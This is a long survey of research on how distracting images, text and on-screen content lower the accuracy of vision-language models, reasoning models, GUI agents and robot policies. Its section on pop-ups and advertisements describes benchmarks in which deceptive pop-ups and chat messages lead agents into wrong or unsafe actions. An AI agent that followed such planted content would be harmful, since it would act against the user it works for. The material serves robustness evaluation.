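InternVL3 behaved similarly. When it had chosen the right image, deleting the others restored its accuracy, but naming the right one didn't. Deletion was the worst strategy for LLaVA-OneVision because the model so often discarded the image it needed.

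The 2.3 points are an average of very different results, though. For Qwen2.5-VL with five distractors, naming the image raised scores substantially on two benchmarks and lowered them on the other three.

| Benchmark | Relevant image alone | Six images | Six images, relevant one named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 87.7% | 67.7% | 79.3% |
| What'sUp | 97.1% | 74.1% | 85.5% |
| CV-Bench | 78.3% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
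| MIMIC | 74.6% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| BLINK | 64.8% | 58.8% | 54.5% |

The prompt itself is a more likely cause of the worse counting than knowing the right image, since it adds a preamble and ends with a different instruction about how to format the answer. With a single distractor on CV-Bench, switching to this prompt lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 66.4%, a bigger loss than the distractor had caused. Testing the same prompt with only the relevant image would have measured the prompt's effect, but Huynh and colleagues left that case out on the grounds that there is nothing to select.

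Comparing results within each prompt can avoid this problem. Going from one distractor to five lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 9.4 points under the ordinary prompt and 4.5 under the prompt that names the image. On this estimate, knowing the target prevents about half of the additional loss, a much larger share than 2.3 out of 13.1, and the other half is in-context corruption.

In the CLEVR row, Qwen2.5-VL picked the right image 99.4% of the time when asked to, yet telling it which image mattered still raised its accuracy by 11.6 points. So it can identify the relevant image but doesn't make full use of that ability when it is only asked the question. Even with the image named, its accuracy remained 8.4 points below its clean score.

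### Is it the length or the content?

Extra images add irrelevant content, but they also make the input longer. Huynh and colleagues allowed up to 1,280 tokens per image, so five distractors could add 6,400 tokens. If length alone hurt performance, it wouldn't matter what the distractors showed.

Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026), in *More Images, More Problems?*, argue that input length is the main reason extra images hurt. They created MIMIC, whose counting questions Huynh and colleagues later adapted. In their key experiment, Das and colleagues gave a model ten images, three of which contained the objects to be counted, and asked for the exact total. They shortened the input by averaging neighbouring image tokens. Cutting the tokens to between a quarter and an eighth of their original number raised accuracy for LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 without any retraining.

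Averaging shortens the input, but it also discards visual detail. A control experiment removed detail without changing the input's length by shrinking each picture and enlarging it again before the vision encoder processed it. This didn't produce the gains, which suggests they came from the shorter input. LLaVA-OneVision did best when all ten images together took up about as many tokens as one or two images normally would.

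Das and colleagues also tested pasting all the images into one grid, with about the same total number of tokens. LLaVA-OneVision-7B improved from 29.1% to 35.9% on counting but fell from 72.4% to 68.2% on naming the object that all the images share. Combining the images gave no consistent benefit, much as in LoCoVQA, so the number of separate images probably isn't the problem in itself.

These experiments are good evidence that length matters. But they never changed what the distractors showed, so they can't establish that content doesn't matter. Huynh and colleagues tested this by replacing every distractor with a solid black image of the same size, which keeps the number and positions of the tokens. Accuracy then fell by only 0.9 points with one black image and 3.2 with five, compared with 3.7 and 13.3 for real distractors. The share of the loss due to content is therefore

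$$\frac{13.3 - 3.2}{13.3} \approx 76\%$$

This share varies widely between benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy drop for Qwen2.5-VL with five extra images.

| Benchmark | Real distractors (points) | Black images (points) | Share due to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 20.0 | 1.7 | 91% |
| What'sUp | 23.0 | 2.6 | 89% |
| BLINK | 6.1 | 1.1 | 82% |
| CV-Bench | 11.5 | 2.9 | 75% |
| MIMIC | 5.2 | 4.0 | 24% |

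On MIMIC, most of Qwen2.5-VL's loss comes from length, as Das and colleagues concluded from their own benchmark. Content accounts for more of the loss in the other two models, at 44% for InternVL3 and 63% for LLaVA-OneVision. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark.

MIMIC stands out mainly because its real distractors do so little harm. Their content lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by only 1.2 points beyond the drop from black images, against 5 to 20 points on the other benchmarks. The drop from black images varied less, at 4.0 points on MIMIC and 1.1 to 2.9 on the others. A plausible reason the real distractors do little harm is that they contain none of the objects to be counted, so a street scene without dogs doesn't change the number of dogs. In What'sUp, a distractor shows some other object on, under or beside a piece of furniture, which looks much like an answer to the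 question.

The two studies also set different tasks. Huynh and colleagues used questions with one relevant image, while Das and colleagues often spread the objects over several images, so the model had to add up what it found. When all the objects were in one image, raising the number of distractors from 1 to 34 lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 79.0% to 66.5%. When they were in two images, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 12.5%. Larger and newer models, including the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL-8B, also did worse as the objects were spread over more images.

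Other work confirms that even empty input can hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), which covers text-only models, reports that replacing irrelevant text with blank space reduced the losses, but most models still did substantially worse as the input grew. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL 32B, which is newer and larger than the three models that Huynh and colleagues tested. When blank images replaced the pictures in 16 worked examples, its accuracy on all three tasks fell below its accuracy with no examples.

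The 76% is a rough estimate. A black image may be unusually easy to ignore, so the control may understate how much the same number of tokens would hurt in a real photograph. The calculation also assumes that the effects of length and content are separate and add up. For LLaVA-OneVision on CLEVR, it gives a content share of 119%, because the model scored 1.4 points higher with five black images than with none.

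### Where the distractors get in

*Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence of how an extra image's content can affect the answer. Qwen2.5-VL 3B had to choose between a correct caption for one image, a caption for a second image, and a caption that merged the two. With one image, it favoured the correct caption. With both, that preference largely disappeared and the merged caption became more likely.

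Such mixing could happen in at least two ways. The relevant image's tokens could take in information from the distractors that precede them, contaminating the model's representation of that image. Or the question's tokens could take in information from the distractors directly. Which route causes the errors matters because several proposed remedies block only the one between images.

Huynh and colleagues investigated this only in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first measuring where its attention goes. Over 90% of the attention from the readout token, which produces the answer, went to text. Adding five distractor images multiplied the number of image tokens by six but raised their share of this attention only from 3.6% to 5.1%. The question's share peaked at 46% in layer 14 (the layers are numbered 0 to 27).

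The question's tokens placed 10% to 15% of their attention on images. The relevant image received 57% to 66% of that share with one distractor, and 23% to 39% with five. An even split over six images would give it 17%, so the model does favour the right image, but the five distractors together still received most of the image attention.

### What happens when the routes are cut

Attention weights show where information could flow, but not whether it changes the answer. Huynh and colleagues tested for that effect by blocking attention connections, a method called attention knockout. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotation of the answer options. By that standard, the model got 2,323 questions right on clean input but wrong with five distractors, and 4,118 right both times. They then blocked different connections in layers 9 to 17 and counted how many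 questions in the first group became right and how many in the second became wrong.

| Connections blocked in layers 9–17 | Broken answers repaired | Sound answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| From distractors to everything else | 56% | 5% |
| From distractors to the text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| From everything earlier to each image | 10% | 57% |
| From distractors to the readout token only | 3% | 2% |

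Blocking the path from distractors to text repaired about 1,090 answers and damaged about 200. Blocking attention between images repaired about 230 and damaged about 2,350. The last row is a useful check because it shows that tampering with attention repairs few answers by accident. It also suggests that the readout token rarely picks up interference directly from the distractors.

One question asks where the wineglass is, and the model gets it wrong with distractors present. The average attention figures suggest how this probably happens:

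1. The six photographs enter as tokens, followed by the question and its options. None of the distractors contains a wineglass.
2. In the middle layers, the question's tokens draw on all six photographs. The relevant one gets the largest share, but the others together get more, so the representation of the question now includes irrelevant material about where things are.
3. Around layer 14, the readout token draws on the question's tokens and takes over this mixture. The model chooses a wrong option.

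When Huynh and colleagues blocked attention between the images, the model's answer stayed wrong, since the question's tokens could still attend to every image. When they blocked the text tokens from attending to the distractors, the model answered correctly. This sets the text tokens' attention weights on the distractors to zero, and the softmax redistributes that weight among the remaining tokens, including those of the relevant image. The improvement may therefore come partly from more attention to the relevant image as well as from less attention to the distractors.

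Irrelevant details therefore seem to travel the same way as the relevant details that Zhang and colleagues traced in LLaVA models given a single image.

The comparison with blocking between images is not entirely fair, because that knockout cuts every image, including the relevant one, off from everything before it. This includes the system prompt and the first token, where language models tend to put excess attention. Some of the 57% damage could come from losing access to these earlier tokens rather than from separating the images. Blocking only the links from distractors to the relevant image would be a cleaner test.

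The 10% also depends heavily on CLEVR, which had 1,331 of the 2,323 broken answers. Blocking between images repaired only 4% of those on CLEVR. On BLINK, which had just 89 broken answers, it repaired 53%, slightly more than the 49% from blocking distractors to text. Blocking distractors to text was much more consistent, repairing between 44% and 54% on every benchmark.

Repeating the knockouts in other layers shows that mixing between images does matter early on. The table gives the share of broken answers repaired.

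| Connections blocked | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–27 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From distractors to everything else | 34% | 56% | 7% | 76% |
| From distractors to the text after the images | 19% | 47% | 7% | 57% |
| From everything earlier to each image | 29% | 10% | 3% | 12% |

In layers 0 to 8, isolating the images from one another repaired more answers than shielding the text from the distractors. Das and colleagues observed a consistent pattern in LLaVA-OneVision, where image tokens attended to other images mostly in the early layers and to their own image from about the middle of the network. Across all layers, blocking every connection from the distractors repaired 76% of broken answers, while blocking only their connections to the text repaired 57%. The difference suggests that a sizeable minority of the errors depend on connections other than those to the text.

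Even when every connection from the distractors was blocked in every layer, 24% of the broken answers stayed wrong. No other token could use the distractors' content, so that content can't be the reason. The distractors still took up places in the sequence, which shifted the positions of the relevant image and the question, and position alone was enough to change accuracy in the 2024 tests. Some of these answers may also have been so uncertain that any change to the input would flip them.

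## Does longer reasoning protect a model from distraction?

Writing out its steps can help a reasoning model identify irrelevant material and ignore it, as Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did with the note about wave frequency in Distract-Bench. But each step also becomes input for the next, so a distractor that enters the reasoning trace early can influence every later step.

Comparisons of reasoning models with their base models have given conflicting results. Sun and colleagues found that distractors reduced accuracy more in reasoning models than in their base models, but on Liu and colleagues' science questions, two reasoning models mostly lost slightly less accuracy than their base models. A more direct test is whether a single model resists distraction better when it reasons for longer. Researchers first ran this test with text.

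### Inverse scaling in text-only models

Longer reasoning usually raises accuracy. When accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, researchers call it inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce it. In one task, each prompt begins with "You have an apple and an orange", continues with one to five distractors, and ends with the question of how many fruits you have. The distractors are either numerical statements (about probabilities, for example) or snippets of Python code, and the answer is always two.

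The length of the reasoning was varied in two ways. In the controlled setup, the model was told how much to think. In the natural setup, the model decided for itself, and five sampled answers to each question were ranked by length.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on the numerical distractors in both setups, and to about 80% on the code distractors when it was told to think longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five numerical distractors fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest in the natural setup, but not in the controlled one. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and in the controlled setup it handled the code distractors better when it reasoned for longer. All three models date from 2025.

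The traces often show a model starting with the distractors, considering the simple answer, then returning to the distractors and getting the question wrong. Gema and colleagues also noticed that models try to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is often useful.

Irrelevant text doesn't always cause inverse scaling, though. On Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems with an added irrelevant sentence, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which applied the five-answer ranking to other text tasks, suggests that the kind of distractor matters. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two. With distractors that closely resembled relevant material, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model.

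The effect of reasoning may also depend on model size. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested how well models ignore stray instructions inside a reference text. Turning on reasoning made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this, but helped larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

### The same test with pictures

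In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues extended the ranking method to VLMs. Their dataset, Idis, has over 277,000 items derived from 4,050 photographs and about 3,150 mathematics problems with diagrams. For each photograph, the model must classify the main object into one of nine classes, such as dog, fish or vehicle.

An image-editing model added one to four objects to each photograph. The objects were either aligned with the right answer (a birdcage near a bird), in conflict with it (a birdcage near a vehicle) or irrelevant to every class (a television). For the mathematics problems, a program placed extra figures to the right of the unchanged diagram. In a circle problem, another circle counts as aligned, a quadrilateral as conflicting and a table as irrelevant.

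Text distractors were either part of the picture, such as a wrong class name or a handwritten formula, or sentences in the prompt. Photographs with class names drawn on them make up nearly half of the dataset. Only the mathematics problems had distractors in the prompt, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote.

Ranking each question's five answers by length controls for question difficulty. If a model wrote 900 tokens on hard questions and 300 on easy ones, long reasoning would look harmful even if the difficulty of the questions caused the errors. With the ranking, each question contributes one answer to each of the five length groups, so all the groups contain the same questions.

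Bae and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, Intern-S1-mini and R1-OneVision-7B. Added objects lowered accuracy at every reasoning length but didn't make the reasoning traces longer. Qwen's traces for the photographs shrank slightly, from an average of 397 tokens with one object to 361 with four. Conflicting objects did the most harm, while aligned objects did almost none. On the mathematics problems, irrelevant tables did the most harm. Text drawn into the picture had much the same effect as added objects.

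Irrelevant sentences added to the prompt made reasoning traces longer and less accurate, as they do in text-only models. Qwen wrote 2,558 words on average with one added sentence and 3,181 with four. Of the 623 extra words, 553 were in sentences that mentioned a distractor. The table shows how often Qwen mentioned each kind of distractor on the mathematics problems.

| Distractors | Traces that mention one | Share of words in sentences that mention one |
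|---|---|---|
| One figure | 24.7% | 2.5% |
| Four figures | 25.6% | 2.5% |
| One sentence | 94.6% | 22.8% |
| Four sentences | 97.3% | 35.7% |

Bae and colleagues hypothesize that a sentence in the prompt is already in the form the model reasons in. The model can restate it, and each restatement becomes context for later steps. The model seems to read the picture roughly once, so extra figures change what it takes from the picture without giving it more to write about.

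The same study's results on Waterbirds don't fit this pattern neatly. In this dataset, models classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and some birds appear against the wrong kind of background. Qwen averaged 636 tokens and 93.6% accuracy when the background matched the bird, compared with 830 tokens and 76.4% when it conflicted. Two of the other three models also wrote much more when the background conflicted. The two groups contain different numbers of pictures, so they can't be the same birds matched one for one, but the gap is large. Visual distraction can probably lengthen a reasoning trace when it makes a rival answer plausible.

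Another weakness of the photograph test is that the question's phrase "main object" can be ambiguous. One picture shows a ray, so the correct answer is "fish". After the edit added a tyre, Qwen mistook the ray for a sea slug, judged the tyre more prominent and answered "vehicle". People had checked that the original object was still there and that nothing covered it, but their criteria didn't include whether it was still the main object. In another item, four dog accessories surround an insect on a flower. "Dog" is the wrong answer, but some of these errors come from the ambiguity of the question.

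### How much of a trace describes the distractor?

Bae and colleagues had another language model list the attributes in each trace, such as "flat body" or "long tail", and assign each one to the target, a distractor or neither. They then computed

$$\text{distractor share} = \frac{\text{attributes that belong to distractors}}{\text{all attributes in the trace}}$$

The distractor share is the percentage of attributes in a reasoning trace that describe the distractor, so a trace with two attributes of the ray and three of the tyre has a share of 60%. On photographs with conflicting distractors, Qwen was right more than 97% of the time when the share was below 20%, and almost never when it was above 50%. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell to zero once the share passed 40%. Adding distractors raised the share but left the total number of attributes about the same.

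Larger distractors also raised the share. In a separate set with pasted objects of controlled size, Qwen's accuracy fell from 96.1% with small objects to 94.0% with large ones, and R1-OneVision's fell from 92.9% to 88.3%.

The thresholds look dramatic partly because a model's conclusion affects its attribute count. The extraction rules count a class name as an attribute whenever it appears, so a trace that concludes "vehicle" gains a distractor attribute from that conclusion. A model that has already settled on the tyre will also go on to describe it.

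Bae and colleagues used a form of attention knockout to test whether the written attributes affect the answer. They let the model finish its trace, then made it answer immediately while they blocked the answer's attention to certain words in every layer. Blocking the words about distractors raised accuracy, while blocking the words about the target lowered it. The answer therefore draws on what the model wrote in its trace.

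This is good evidence about the step from trace to answer, but it can't show why the distractor got into the trace, because the intervention starts after the trace is complete. The model may have misinterpreted the image before it started the trace, in which case a direct answer would have been wrong too. The knockout also cuts only direct links, and other words in the trace may already carry the same information.

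### Is the length itself harmful?

On Idis, longer answers to the same question were generally less accurate. Question difficulty can't explain this, because the question is the same, but confusion in a particular attempt could. A model that misreads the image may reconsider for several hundred tokens and then answer wrongly, in which case the misreading would have caused both the length and the error.

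Separating these explanations requires changing the reasoning length and checking whether accuracy changes too. Bae and colleagues tried this by giving the models budgets of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens in the prompt. The three budgets gave nearly identical lengths, so they concluded that such prompts don't control reasoning in VLMs. But all three budgets produced much longer traces than the ordinary prompt did, with almost the same accuracy. This is evidence against length itself lowering accuracy, at least in these models.

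Their test of image resolution fits the confusion explanation. When they shrank the pictures to a few hundred tokens or fewer, reasoning traces got longer and accuracy fell, and a poor view of the object seems to cause both.

Some evidence suggests that extra reasoning can itself do harm. Bae and colleagues also ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash on Idis and report that it was consistently less accurate on its high thinking setting than on its low one. Claude Opus 4's accuracy also declined in the controlled setup, where Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much more steeply, but only when the model determined its own reasoning length, so confusion could have caused both the longer reasoning and the errors.

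### Reasoning away from the picture

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, varied reasoning length by stopping three open reasoning models at commas, full stops or line breaks and having them answer immediately. Accuracy rose over the early steps and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on the picture, it fell by more than two points from its peak, which nearly cancelled the gain from reasoning.

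Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the errors of one model, Vision-R1. Misreadings of the picture accounted for 55.2% and faulty logic for 33.1%. Many of the misreadings disappeared when the model stopped earlier, but the researchers counted an error as recoverable if any earlier stopping point gave the right answer. They call this a loose measure because a model that wavers between four options will often pass through the right one. The two-point decline is a more reliable measure.

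Their explanation is "visual forgetting", in which the model relies less and less on the image as it generates more text. In their example, attention to the image falls to almost nothing. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern on four benchmarks, where attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens and then declines steadily.

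Every new token automatically takes a share of the attention, which explains some of that decline but not all of it. On the Idis mathematics problems with added figures, image tokens made up 13% of Qwen's context but received only about 2% of its attention.

"Forgetting" may still be too strong. *VisionPulse* (2026) shows that attention in Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking returns to the image whenever the model checks a visual detail, such as a handle. The better evidence for Tian and colleagues' account is that average accuracy rose by about 1.5 points when they inserted the image again at four places in the reasoning trace. They also trained a model with checks on the image throughout its reasoning, and it beat the strongest comparable model by 2.0 points on mathematics benchmarks and 3.2 on general ones.

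None of these tests added distractors, but they suggest why reasoning might fail to undo a distractor's effect. If a model extracts most of its information from the picture at the start, its later steps mainly rework that early description. If the description presents the tyre as the most prominent object, the model would have to process the picture again to correct it.

### Newer models in crowded scenes

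Using more computation to answer a question often helps VLMs. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that standard methods from text-only models also work well for VLMs, improving small models by up to 30%. Its experiments didn't test distractors, so the gains could come entirely from questions that are hard for other reasons.

In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) test something closer to distraction. They ask models about one object among many similar ones in a scene, such as the plant whose pot has vertical yellow and white stripes. On average, 47.7 other objects of the same category surround each target. The table compares less and more reasoning on a subset of their questions, using the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen and the low and high effort settings of Gemini.

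| Model | Attributes, less | Attributes, more | Counting, less | Counting, more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.2 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.3 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 66.7 |

Mundra and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't reliably help. In their main results, however, GPT-5's accuracy on the attribute questions for real photographs rose from 32.0% with minimal reasoning to 52.8% with medium reasoning. People scored 89.3%. A little reasoning may therefore help a lot even where more adds nothing, as in Tian and colleagues' curves.

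The crowd of similar objects does lower accuracy, since most models improved when Mundra and colleagues greyed out everything except a window around the target. But the questions also contain long descriptions, and reasoning may help models more with those than with the crowd.

### Cropping and zooming

Some models can crop or enlarge part of a picture while they reason. This could protect them better than reasoning in words, because a good crop leaves the distractors out. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about tiny details in busy streets, shelves, documents and maps. With a crop tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 16.3% to 56.0% and GPT-5.4's from 14.3% to 31.2%, but Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's rose only from 8.3% to 11.4%. A majority vote of three people scored 63.0%. Cropping more often did not guarantee a better score, since GPT-5.4 made about 11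 crops per question and Gemini fewer than four.

A crop also makes the target bigger, and that may be the larger benefit. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) tested agents that search drawings for small symbols. Enlarging the same crops without adding detail raised GPT-5.6's score by 0.11, and using the original pixels added just 0.01. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better with crops they chose themselves than with fixed tiles. Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL failed at choosing their own crops because they gave unreliable coordinates.

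A bad crop can also mislead a model. *Test-time Scaling over Perception* (2026) argues that early mistakes about where to look reinforce themselves. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), researchers replaced the crops requested by Mini-o3, an open model, with random ones. Its accuracy fell by 64.2 points, and its crops per question rose from 2.1 to 9.1 as it retried. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B instead recognised a blank crop as a tool failure and went back to the original picture.

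Even a crop of the right area can make a distractor more prominent. In an example from *LookWise* (2026), a model was shown a street photograph and asked what is prohibited when driving there. It correctly answered "speeding" from the whole photograph, but when it was also given a crop of the signs "20 ZONE" and "SLOW DOWN!", it answered "slow down".

In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on a photograph of a woman holding up a TV remote as if taking a picture, so that her pose is the misleading cue. Claude Haiku 5.5 called the remote a smartphone even with a zoom tool and its highest thinking level. DeepEyes, an open model trained to zoom, enlarged the whole remote and wrote that the crop confirmed it was a smartphone. When Lin and colleagues gave DeepEyes the same crop in a new conversation, without the rest of the photograph or its earlier reasoning, it answered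 "TV remote".

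## What goes wrong on screens, in robots, in clinics and in document search?

In the tests described so far, a distracted model gave a wrong answer to a test question. When a VLM operates a browser or a robot arm, or advises someone who acts on its answer, distraction can have four kinds of consequence:

- a wrong answer, such as a sales figure from the wrong page
- a wrong action, such as accepting an offer in a pop-up that the user never asked about
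- an abandoned task, when the model stops or runs out of steps before it reaches the goal
- a needless refusal, when the model says it can't answer although the evidence is in its input

A wrong action can do damage before anyone can check it. Many benchmarks report only whether the task succeeded, so their scores don't distinguish wrong actions from abandoned tasks.

### Pop-ups, advertisements and chat messages

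An agent that operates a computer usually takes a screenshot, decides on the next click or keystroke, and repeats. *Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested one round of this loop on 1,198 simulated screens, each with a user's goal and a distractor. On 662 of them, a pop-up box covers the home page of a web shop and suggests something other than what the user wants. The others have an invented search result among real ones (250), an invented product among recommendations (176), or chat messages that recommend a different action (110).

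The model's next action counts as right, distracted (it follows the distractor) or invalid (it matches nothing available on the screen). The table shows the results, in percentages, for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the ten models, first with only the screenshot and then with a written list of the available actions.

| Scenario | Screenshot: right | Distracted | Invalid | With list: right | Distracted | Invalid |
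|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up box | 86.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 73.0 | 26.0 | 0.9 |
| Search | 94.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 84.4 | 15.2 | 0.4 |
| Recommendations | 92.1 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 94.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Chat | 24.6 | 19.1 | 60.9 | 67.3 | 30.0 | 13.6 |

(Some rows add up to more than 100 because a vaguely worded action can match both a right and a distracted one.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the distractor on the pop-up screens 11.9% of the time, and GLM-4v did so 59.1% of the time. Both models are now outdated.

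The list was meant to make the screen easier to perceive. It nearly eliminated GPT-4o's invalid actions on pop-ups but quadrupled the distracted ones. One possible reason is that the list puts the distractor into the prompt as text. Bae and colleagues found that reasoning models devote far more reasoning to irrelevant sentences in the prompt than to irrelevant figures in the picture.

A failure with a pop-up would go like this:

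1. The user asks the agent to browse a web shop. The screenshot shows the home page behind a coupon offer, which has a button to accept, a "No thanks" button and a cross.
2. The agent should click "No thanks" or the cross, but it chooses the button to accept.
3. In a live browser, this click could open a sign-up form, and the agent might start filling it in.

Ma and colleagues measured only the second step, since each of their items is a single screen, and they leave the severity of the consequences to later work. Their main results also don't include the same screens without distractors, so 6.5% isn't a flip rate. The chat scenario is close to an attack because the messages tell the agent what to do. In a small test with eight goals, rewording pop-ups to mislead GPT-4o raised its rate of distracted actions from 5% to 40%.

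### What happens after the click

To see how an interruption affects the rest of a task, testers have to let the agent continue. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 236 tasks on a simulated Android phone. In one condition, an unexpected window, a system alert or a jump to another app interrupted the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

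| | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.1 | 94.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9 | 61.9 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3 | 55.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.7 | 59.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 52.1 | 38.1 | 14.0 |

The three closed models each lost between 22 and 26 tasks, while people lost none. A task counted as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, so an agent run only once would fail more tasks.

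These interruptions differ from distractors in questions because they change the right next action, though not the goal. The agent has to close the window or return to the app before it can continue. It could therefore fail because it can't recover from the interruption, even if it never treats the pop-up as part of its task.

Gan and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't make agents more robust, but their conclusion rests on an average over ten kinds of trouble. Most of these have little to do with irrelevant content; some replace the agent's clicks with wrong ones, for example. On interruptions alone, the reasoning version lost fewer points than the non-reasoning version in three of four pairs, and the gap was large for Qwen3-VL-8B. The exception was GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an open model built for operating screens, which lost 13.1 points with reasoning and 9.7 without.

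*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and measured unsafe actions separately from failed tasks. It used 207 tasks on saved copies of websites such as Amazon and the BBC and on five Android apps. Each task had a clean version and a noisy one, with additions such as cookie banners, autoplaying videos, embedded advertisements and incoming calls. Some of the noise, such as small fonts and slow loading, adds no irrelevant content, so the results don't measure the effects of distraction alone.

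The test covered seven agent frameworks, which turn a model's output into clicks and keystrokes. Six ran on GPT-5.5 and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts of up to ten steps. In a pilot, people completed every sampled noisy task within ten steps.

Every framework completed fewer tasks with noise. The completion rate of the most successful one, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager's fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The two phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, each completed 14 of 35 tasks without noise. With noise, Mobile-Agent-E completed nine and AppAgent completed three.

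OpenManus had the smallest proportional loss among the web agents, 13.8%. But it worked from text that its tools returned rather than from screenshots, so some of the visual noise may not have reached it.

Noise also made the agents less safe. Claude Computer Use avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of clean runs but only 78.6% of noisy ones, and AppAgent's rate fell from 100% to 54.3%. A run counted as unsafe if the agent took an action listed as harmful for that task or landed on a page used as a placeholder for real harm, with a message saying the agent had been hijacked. No agent made a real purchase or leaked real data.

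A success rate alone isn't enough, because an agent can complete its task but do something unsafe on the way, or take a very different route to the same result. When an agent succeeded both with and without noise, the number of edits needed to turn one route into the other averaged 81% of the clean route's length. Noise doesn't account for all of that difference, since two clean runs would also differ somewhat.

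Agents may also abandon tasks, though this is harder to count. AppAgent completed the fewest tasks, yet its routes changed least when noise was added. Wu and colleagues suggest that it may have stopped early or made few attempts to recover. An agent that keeps trying has fewer steps left for the task, because closing banners counts towards the limit of ten. Long tasks are already hard for these agents. *PrecogUI* (2026) reports success rates above 91% on tasks of fewer than five steps and about 50% on tasks of more than 15.

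The results for individual kinds of noise are less reliable than the overall ones. Wu and colleagues report that the agents completed no phone tasks when there were incoming calls or pop-up notifications. But the benchmark divides 35 phone tasks among seven kinds of noise, or about five each, and the agents completed only 40% of phone tasks without noise. A drop to zero for one kind of noise could therefore mean that each agent failed two more tasks.

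Other benchmarks add interruptions that are not deceptive. *ENVS* (2026) simulates a second person who takes notes or opens folders in other programs while the agent works. *AgentHijack* (2026) places subtitles from a music or video player over the desktop.

### Robots that reach for the wrong object

A vision-language-action model is a VLM that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs movements for a robot arm. When irrelevant objects lie nearby, the arm usually still moves competently. According to *TAG* (2026), it typically fails by narrowly missing the target or picking up the wrong object, rather than by attempting movements it can't perform.

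The spoon task comes from a simulated test in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026). If a fork lies beside the spoon, the robot might reach smoothly but pick up the fork and carry it to the towel, which the test would record as a failed attempt. In a real kitchen, this mistake would hardly matter with a fork, but it would matter if the robot were handing someone a knife.

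The test uses three kinds of distractor: objects similar to the target, unrelated objects, and objects of the same type as the target that differ in some property. The last kind can make the instruction ambiguous, for example if it just says "spoon" and the table has two spoons of different colours. The success rate rose and fell irregularly when there were only a few of these same-type distractors, even with 200 attempts per condition, so a test with one added object could be misleading.

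*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters simulated manipulation tasks in seven ways, which allows a comparison between irrelevant changes and other difficulties. The table shows average success rates for OpenVLA, an early open model, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version with improved training.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
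| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Layout of the objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| Camera | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting state | 3.5% | 31.9% |

Both models coped best with a changed background. A new camera view or starting state hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance far more than irrelevant scenery did. Changing the layout of the objects also hurt performance more than changing the background, especially in one group of tasks, where OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 59.1% of the time. However, a new layout can also require a different movement, so distraction may not explain the whole difference.

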